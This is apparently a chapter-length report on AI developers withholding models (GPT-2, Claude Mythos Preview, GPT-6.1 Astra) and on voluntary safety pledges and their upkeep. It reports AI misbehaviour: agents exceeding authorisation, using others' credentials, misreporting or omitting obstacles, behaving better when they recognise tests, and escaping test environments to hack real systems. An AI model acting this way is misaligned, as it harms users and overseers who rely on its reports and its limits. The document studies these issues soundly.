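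Some users preferred GPT-4o for creative writing. Others liked its warmth, or regarded it as a friend or partner and described losing it as a bereavement. They were adults with long experience of the product, and the OpenAI and MIT trial had not shown that it harmed the average user. But people who depend on something usually value it highly, so their grief cannot show whether GPT-4o was good for them. It could have both helped and harmed the same person, for example by making them less lonely in the evenings but also less likely to go out.

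OpenAI had some warning of this reaction. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024, nine months before the first removal. Both heavy users and others seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI could have assessed how replacing the earlier model would affect people attached to it.

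## AI models held back from release: GPT-2 in 2019 and frontier models in 2026

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. In a few other cases, AI developers have built a model and then withheld it from the public, at least for a time. The first case to attract wide attention was GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-4 that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs.

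OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released those versions later that year, in May (355 million parameters), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion).

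### Nine months of studying GPT-2

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI and its partners studied how convincing the model's text was, how detectable it was, and whether people were misusing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They picked the most readable three or four of 20 attempts by each version and asked people how credible they were. People found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two largest versions scored about 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles. Picking the best attempts by hand made the model look better, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with automatic screening, and the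 largest version was then only slightly better than the 774-million-parameter one. People who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

This supported releasing the largest version, because a propagandist who already had the previous one would gain little from it. But it also meant the version OpenAI released in August could already write news that readers trusted about as much as the *Times*.

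A simple program that looked at words and pairs of words could tell the smallest GPT-2 model's text from human writing 88 per cent of the time, but the largest model's only 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI then built a better detector that was right about 95 per cent of the time. False alarms would still be a problem, as with OpenAI's counts of users in distress. If one post in 100 came from GPT-2, a detector that was 95 per cent accurate on both genuine and fake posts would wrongly flag about five genuine posts for every fake it caught.

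Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it quickly learned to produce text expressing each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. A platform could therefore suspect an account even if the detector flagged only one or two of every hundred posts.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe. They gave three reasons for releasing the larger versions: the lack of visible misuse, the benefits people had found, and what OpenAI had learned from its partners. They did not say how credible or hard to detect GPT-2's text would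 have to be for OpenAI to withhold the model.

### Hype, closed science and copies

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing other scientists from checking its work. The publicity may have done some harm. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to press coverage of the announcement, and found that these discussions had declined by mid-May.

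OpenAI partly answered the complaint about closed science by giving four research groups access to GPT-2, but it chose the groups itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors might fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access.

Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University separately replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse afterwards. Either the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared, or the people likely to misuse the model were not posting on public forums. In both cases, the last few months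 of delay probably gave very little protection.

The best argument for delaying GPT-2 is that it made other developers more careful. Solaiman and colleagues note that the researchers behind GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news, also released it in steps. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, kept some of its own models private, and the software company Salesforce published an analysis of social effects with its model. But these developers may have been responding to the same worries rather than to OpenAI's example. The norm of caution was also weak, as OpenAI itself opened ChatGPT to everyone in 2022. OpenAI has since attributed the GPT-2 delay to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a single jump.

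A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and that someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. According to the paper, substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

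### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's developers, later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations under a programme named Project Glasswing. The company's stated reason was that the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

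The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", although Anthropic hoped eventually to let its customers use models of this class safely. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the system card, says that automatic filters checked for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. The card is 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

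Some people again suspected hype. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread in which people recalled GPT-2 and asked whether the talk about Mythos was marketing. The evidence was much stronger this time. In 2019 OpenAI worried about what people might do with convincing text, which nobody could confirm or refute in advance, whereas a web browser's maker can check whether a reported flaw exists. The public still had to take most of the list on trust, because publishing a flaw before it was repaired would help attackers.

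Holding back a general-purpose model also denies it to people who have no interest in hacking. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could hack web browsers, so mathematicians could not use it either. WaveSpeed reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic was then selling.

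Anthropic later withheld the dangerous abilities rather than the whole model. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable has been on general sale since 1 September, and refuses risky requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an older model. Vetted defenders and researchers can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the software identifies risky requests. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

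### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the new model was to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model as planned.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain named two evaluations on which it had done worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

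The first fault is closely related to persistence, which customers want. Jain said the model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to compile a sales report, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the databases. A less persistent agent stops and reports the problem, while a more persistent one may look for someone else's password. If it then reports that everything went smoothly, the user has no reason to check.

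The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, but does not name who made the final decision. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It was also about to hold its annual conference for software developers, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The announcement may have been sincere, but OpenAI had other reasons to want to look careful that week.

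The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way for outsiders to learn how the company had reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University thought slowing down was beside the point and called for enforceable rules set by governments.

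Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its own security against unauthorised behaviour by models. According to the summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

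This regression looks like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that prevents an agent from finishing a task. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept this regression and not the earlier one. The new fault might be rarer, less serious or easier for a user to notice. Without GPT-6.1's scores and a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI relaxed its standard.

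Similar scores can also hide a decline in behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. As an invented example, suppose an older model recognises half its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and breaks the rules in 4 per cent of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 2 per cent. A newer model that recognises 80 per cent of its tests and breaks the rules in 10 per cent of the rest would get the same score. This illustrates Mowshowitz's worry that a level score means OpenAI is losing ground.

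### Anthropic's pauses of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an essay describing several steps that Anthropic had taken to slow down. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents the six weeks as a delay to a release, but they apply to training, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports. The three main steps were separate:

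- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had found them below "the standard that we believe more capable models require". Existing models stayed on sale.
- **Training.** It postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
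- **Research.** For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The release pause follows from the way Anthropic sells Fable. If only filters keep ordinary customers from using the abilities reserved for vetted users, a more capable model needs better filters. The reason for the training delay was more general. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to make its models harder to steal and better aligned. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

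| Decision | What the developer measured | Threshold | Who outside could check | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Credibility, detectability, talk of misuse | None stated | Four partners, and anyone able to rebuild the model | Effect on society: disinformation and abuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Anthropic's judgement that the industry needed time | Partners, and makers of the affected software | Effect on society: cyberattacks |
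| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within authorisation; honest reporting | An unpublished "bar" | Nobody, from what OpenAI made public | Fault in the model |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Performance of misuse filters | Anthropic's own standard | Possibly evaluators embedded in the company | Effect on society: misuse |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Progress on security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction in January | Possibly the same evaluators | Possible theft of the model, or faults in it |

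When companies held these models back over their effects on society, they were concerned that people would deliberately use them to harm others. None of the decisions concerned jobs, mental health or rights.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement. The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking. But it is evidence against the idea that a company's share price will always fall if it slows down.

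### Two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The six-week wait sets Anthropic back by a few days, mainly because it has continued its smaller-scale research. Its staff can keep finding better methods while the large computers are idle, then start in January with a better plan than they had in November. But Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

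The estimate is good evidence that the delay does not give the world much longer to prepare. The delay is also meant to make the next model safer, which the estimate does not measure. If 100 engineers spend six weeks closing a security gap that could have let a rival government steal the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. Outsiders will need to know what those engineers achieved, and Anthropic has not said what result it would consider good enough.

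The 14-day wait may matter more because it applies to every new generation. Lifland predicts that keeping the wait in place throughout the period when AI is accelerating AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The delays add up over several generations, but each sets progress back by less than 14 days because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

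Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated a larger total delay, 84 days, and was still appalled. He assumed six more generations before Anthropic could lose control of its AI, and no progress during each wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt this longer wait alone, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

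### When rivals continue

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company would mainly change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The biologists who deferred their experiments in 1974 did not face this difficulty because researchers everywhere joined them.

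How much a company achieves by withholding a model on its own depends on the danger. Suppose the model could help hackers, and the company's nearest rival will release an equally capable one in four months. Waiting three months gives defenders three more months to repair their software, but waiting a year gives them only four months, because after that hackers can use the rival's model. Project Glasswing made sense on these terms because it let defenders use the time to work with the model before others could. GPT-2's partners had nine months to study fake news, but they could not make the public less likely to believe it in that time.

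A developer acting alone can more easily deal with a fault specific to one model. If GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its work, OpenAI protects customers from that fault for as long as it withholds the model, whatever competitors sell. The benefit is lost only if customers use something worse instead.

Amodei also believes that a careful company can influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards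 better safety. He thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify this, since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

OpenAI's decisions that September show that rivals sometimes slow down too. They came after an earlier essay by Amodei calling for a slower pace, but also after OpenAI's own agents had misbehaved, so it is hard to attribute them to his example. Lifland doubts that voluntary restraint or even a purely American slowdown could be enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement.

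### Use inside the company

A developer can still use a model that it keeps from customers. Johnson writes that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments, and that some hacked into real systems. Baronchelli cites one of these cases, a coordinated attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A model that can act on the internet can harm companies that aren't its customers, so the risk to public safety may begin well before release.

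For the same reason, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from ChatGPT could protect OpenAI's customers without protecting everyone else. How much it reduced the wider risk depends on how OpenAI's staff continued to use the model. Amodei says Anthropic did restrict internal use of one frontier model, delaying its full internal deployment while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He doesn't name the model or give the test results that led to the decision.

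Internal use also helps a developer build its next model. A company that releases nothing new for six months but uses its best model for research may end up further ahead, while the public has no experience of what is coming. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment as a way to avoid that kind of surprise. Anthropic reduced the problem with Mythos Preview by publishing a long system card and letting outside companies use the model. Usually, though, people outside a company can't know that a withheld model exists unless someone there tells them.

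## Voluntary pledges since 2023 and how far they were kept

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back according to standards they had set themselves, and outsiders could check very little about those decisions. Since 2023, AI companies have also made public promises about how they will test their models and what they will report, often at a government's request.

Voluntary pledges usually start with officials who want action sooner than they could pass a law. They negotiate a text with the companies, whose executives sign it or publicly accept it. A company can also write its own pledge, such as a safety framework, and later rewrite it on its own. Breaking a pledge carries no set penalty. American states can sue companies that mislead the public, as New Mexico did with Meta, but they must first establish what the company promised.

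It is easiest to check whether a pledge was kept when it names an act, states which products it covers, sets a date and produces something the public can see. For example, if a company promises to publish its bias test results for every new model on the day of release, anyone can look for them that day. A company that only promises to make fairness a priority could drop the subject, and nobody outside could prove that it had broken its promise.

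### Eight pledges to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promise to test whether their models can help with weapons or hacking, whether they can copy themselves, and whether they pose societal risks "such as bias and discrimination". They also promise to publish reports that include "discussion of societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias".

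Four of the eight pledges bear directly on societal effects:

| Pledge | Act | Models covered | Date | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, including for societal risks | Tests by staff and outside experts | Major public releases above a threshold | None | A description of the procedures |
| Public reporting, including on societal risks | Publishing a report | Significant public releases above the threshold | None, though each report concerns a release | The report |
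| Research on societal risks | "Prioritize" it | No particular models | None | Nothing specified |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Supporting research, and training for students and workers | No particular models | None | Nothing specified |

The reporting pledge is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to keep, because a single vague paragraph could count as "discussion". Like the other pledges about particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". A company can therefore release a smaller model, or change an existing one, without having to report on it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was probably outside the pledge, since it changed the model's manner much more than its power.

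None of the eight pledges mentions unemployment, mental health or elections. Only the last mentions work, and in it companies agree to help workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". OpenAI had been more candid four months earlier, when it wrote in the GPT-4 system card that its models might automate some jobs and lower some wages.

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House text did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept the pledges, so academics did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight pledges into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the pledge to protect unreleased model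 weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, not that a company's security was poor. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves, but much less reason to keep quiet about their bias tests. Under a better security pledge, companies would let an independent inspector see their defences and publish only a verdict.

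### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

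Unlike most of the 2023 pledges, this one required companies to publish a document by a set date, so outsiders could easily see who was late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. More than a year later, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (which had signed as Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

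It is harder to tell whether a published framework would ever stop a release. An outside panel grades companies for an index run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The panel complained that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

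The Seoul commitments concern severe risks, so a company could keep them without studying effects on jobs or loneliness. Companies have changed whether their safety frameworks cover political effects. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, which is why the company tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own.

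### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any summit required one. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did, although a later version of the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

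In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the world might be less safe. It also thought that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for any company without government help. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old commitment with a promise to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

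According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers for the institute's index called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and asked Anthropic to restore its commitment.

Anthropic's argument about rivals may well be correct, but the company already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. A promise to pause has value mainly when the company would rather continue. If the company can withdraw the promise once that situation looks likely, then recruits, customers and officials were relying only on a description of its current plans. Anthropic did at least change the text openly, so critics could compare the two versions. The change would have been harder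 to detect if a company had kept the old wording and quietly interpreted it more loosely.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks anyway. This is some evidence that the company still takes the idea seriously, but it chose the timing and length of the delay itself, and nobody could have enforced either.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, now says it would support a pause if its main rivals in other countries also joined. These pledges are almost impossible to break because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, the companies haven't defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

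### What 186 release reports contained

There is plenty of evidence on the 2023 pledge to publish reports, and Reuel and colleagues examined it in the most detail. Between July and October 2025 they collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, along with 248 sources published after release, such as papers and online rankings. Outsiders wrote 211 of these later sources, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and the other 20 reported developers' tests of their own models alongside other companies'.

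They looked for the seven topics that Solaiman and colleagues had assigned to the technical base system, and gave each topic a score:

- **0**: no evaluation reported.
- **1**: a vague mention, such as "We check for bias."
- **2**: a concrete result, but little about how the developer got it.
- **3**: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

For environmental and financial costs they adapted the scale, since a developer reports those as hardware and resources used rather than as test scores. Here is how an invented report on an invented model might fare:

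| Topic | What the report contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | "We test our model for harmful stereotypes." | 1 |
| Sensitive content | The model refused 97 per cent of requests on a named set of hateful prompts | 2 |
| Unequal performance across groups | Results in 20 languages, with the questions, sample sizes and settings | 3 |
| Environmental costs | Nothing | 0 |
| Privacy | "The model may sometimes reveal personal data." | 1 |
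| Financial costs | Nothing | 0 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | Nothing | 0 |

The total is 7, an average of 1.0 per topic on a scale that runs to 3. This would put the report well above the real average. The report would score 3 for languages even if its results showed that the model was nearly useless in Burmese, because the scale measures only disclosure.

### Developers against outsiders

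In the best-known result from Reuel and colleagues, developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The 0.77 figure seems to include more than the 186 release reports. Weighting their quarterly averages by the number of models released each quarter gives about 0.56 for the release reports alone, and industry's release reports also average 0.56. The 0.77 figure most likely also includes what developers published later, when they had more time and had chosen to write about a particular topic.

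The comparison with outsiders also favors the outsiders, because a release report gets a zero for every topic it omits and an outside paper does not. The researchers found outside papers largely by searching for each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it had something to report about bias. If they had also given that paper zeros for carbon emissions and the other topics, a perfect score of 3 on one of the seven topics would have averaged only 0.43, far below the outside papers' actual average of 2.64.

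Their regression found a gap between developers and outsiders on all seven topics. The odds of reaching a higher level of detail were about 9 to 106 times lower for a developer's source than for an outsider's, depending on the topic. But the two kinds of source entered the sample in different ways, and a regression can't remove that difference. The safer conclusion is that a reader who wants a detailed account of a model's biases will usually have to find it in someone else's paper after the release. The result doesn't show that outsiders would write better release reports if they faced the developer's deadlines and had to cover everything.

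Outsiders also cannot supply some of the information. An academic can buy access to a model and test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much computing power training used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. Outside researchers mostly study popular models, especially American ones, so a little-known model may get no scrutiny.

### Less reporting over time

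The quarterly figures from Reuel and colleagues can be combined into yearly averages for the release reports:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Labour of data workers and moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

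Environmental reporting fell furthest. Developers reported environmental effects in 2022, so the difficulty of measuring them can't be the only reason for the later decline. Reporting on bias fell more slowly and recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out then.

Reuel and colleagues compared each developer with its own past to check whether the average had fallen only because less careful developers had entered the field. Meta had reported in detail on bias for its early models, up to Llama 2 in July 2023, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting also declined. All three had promised the White House in July 2023 to discuss "effects on fairness and bias" in their reports. A vague mention may still keep that promise, because the pledge set no minimum amount of discussion.

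Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 per cent) contained anything about the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. These workers may spend their days reading violent or abusive material so that a model learns to refuse to produce it. Outsiders hardly covered the subject either, because they depend on developers for the facts.

### What developers said about their motives

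In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias got reasonable consideration but was not a priority in the current political climate, and added, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that don't want to look bad report nothing about it.

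Sensitive content gets more attention for similar reasons. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it and worries the businesses that buy it. Unequal performance across groups is less likely to make headlines, and the people it affects may never know that the model works better for other groups.

Interviewees also described practical obstacles, including a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests, particularly for bias, which depends heavily on context. To estimate emissions, a developer needs to know how a data centre gets its electricity, and some companies that rent out computing power won't even disclose the centre's postcode. A law that only required developers to report a number would not solve these problems. But these problems don't explain why a company would stop reporting something it had reported before.

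Ten interviewees are too few to show how common any of these motives is, and most came from Europe or North America. The interviews are more useful for explaining the scores than as independent evidence.

### Effects the study leaves out

Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests, so a developer could get a 3 by clearly describing a badly designed one. They also excluded joint tests by developers and bodies such as METR, because these mostly concern dangers like biological weapons. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. Hugging Face, which employs one of the three lead authors, scored only 0.43, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

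More importantly, the study covered only topics that a developer can usually assess without knowing how people will use the model. It left out effects on employment, trust, inequality and the concentration of power. OpenAI's pages on jobs in the GPT-4 system card would therefore have scored no points, and a report with a perfect 3 on every topic could omit unemployment entirely. This was a sensible choice for a study of technical documents, but it means that the scores cover only the more measurable effects on society. Developers did poorly even on those.

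### Two reviews from 2026

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers some of the missing half. The partnership, a non-profit founded by technology companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations documented their models' effects after release. It rated progress on four practices:

- sharing information about how people use the models;
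- supporting and sharing research on effects on society;
- reporting incidents and violations of the rules;
- sharing feedback from users.

The leading companies had made significant progress on the first practice and moderate progress on the other three. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their own chatbots, so they can study what people use them for while protecting privacy. The rest of the field did worse at reporting incidents. The ratings are rough, however. The partnership rated the rest of the field's progress on usage information "limited" in one summary table and "moderate" in another.

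According to the Partnership on AI, the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect the labour market, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the frequency of most other misuse remains unknown. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security flaws than about wider safety problems. The review found warnings about entry-level jobs, but no research published by the companies on how they source the workers who help make AI or on the abuse of those workers. This lack of research is consistent with the near-zero scores in the release reports.

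The second review, the summer 2026 edition of the index, has a different purpose. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace exactly how a company got its result.

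Some of the companies also appear in the provider scores from Reuel and colleagues, which cover reports issued with models up to 2025:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Social impact reporting (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | C | 0.74 |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | C | 1.30 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.77 |
| Mistral | F | 0.32 |

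Anthropic got the best grade in the index, but its release reports scored below average on social impact, with zeros for environmental impact and labour. DeepSeek failed the index but slightly outscored OpenAI on reporting. These results can both be right because the index gives a lot of weight to catastrophic risks and to how companies govern themselves. The nine indicators in its "Current Harms" area include privacy, watermarking, military use and responses to serious incidents, but none covers employment. Which company is "safest" therefore depends on which effects the reader thinks matter.

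The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in what it measures. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the policy as well as for its conduct. But this one indicator could hardly explain why no company did better than a C+.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

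On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI and is Trump's preferred name for it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 pledges, are not among the six.

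Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, each meant to catch failures in the ones before:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
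3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2023 pledges asked companies to test their models and publish reports, while the accord also covers who inside the company must act on a bad result. An active board committee might have been useful at OpenAI in 2022, when a director learned only informally that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India.

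The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. Some of the commitments will be easier to check than others:

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
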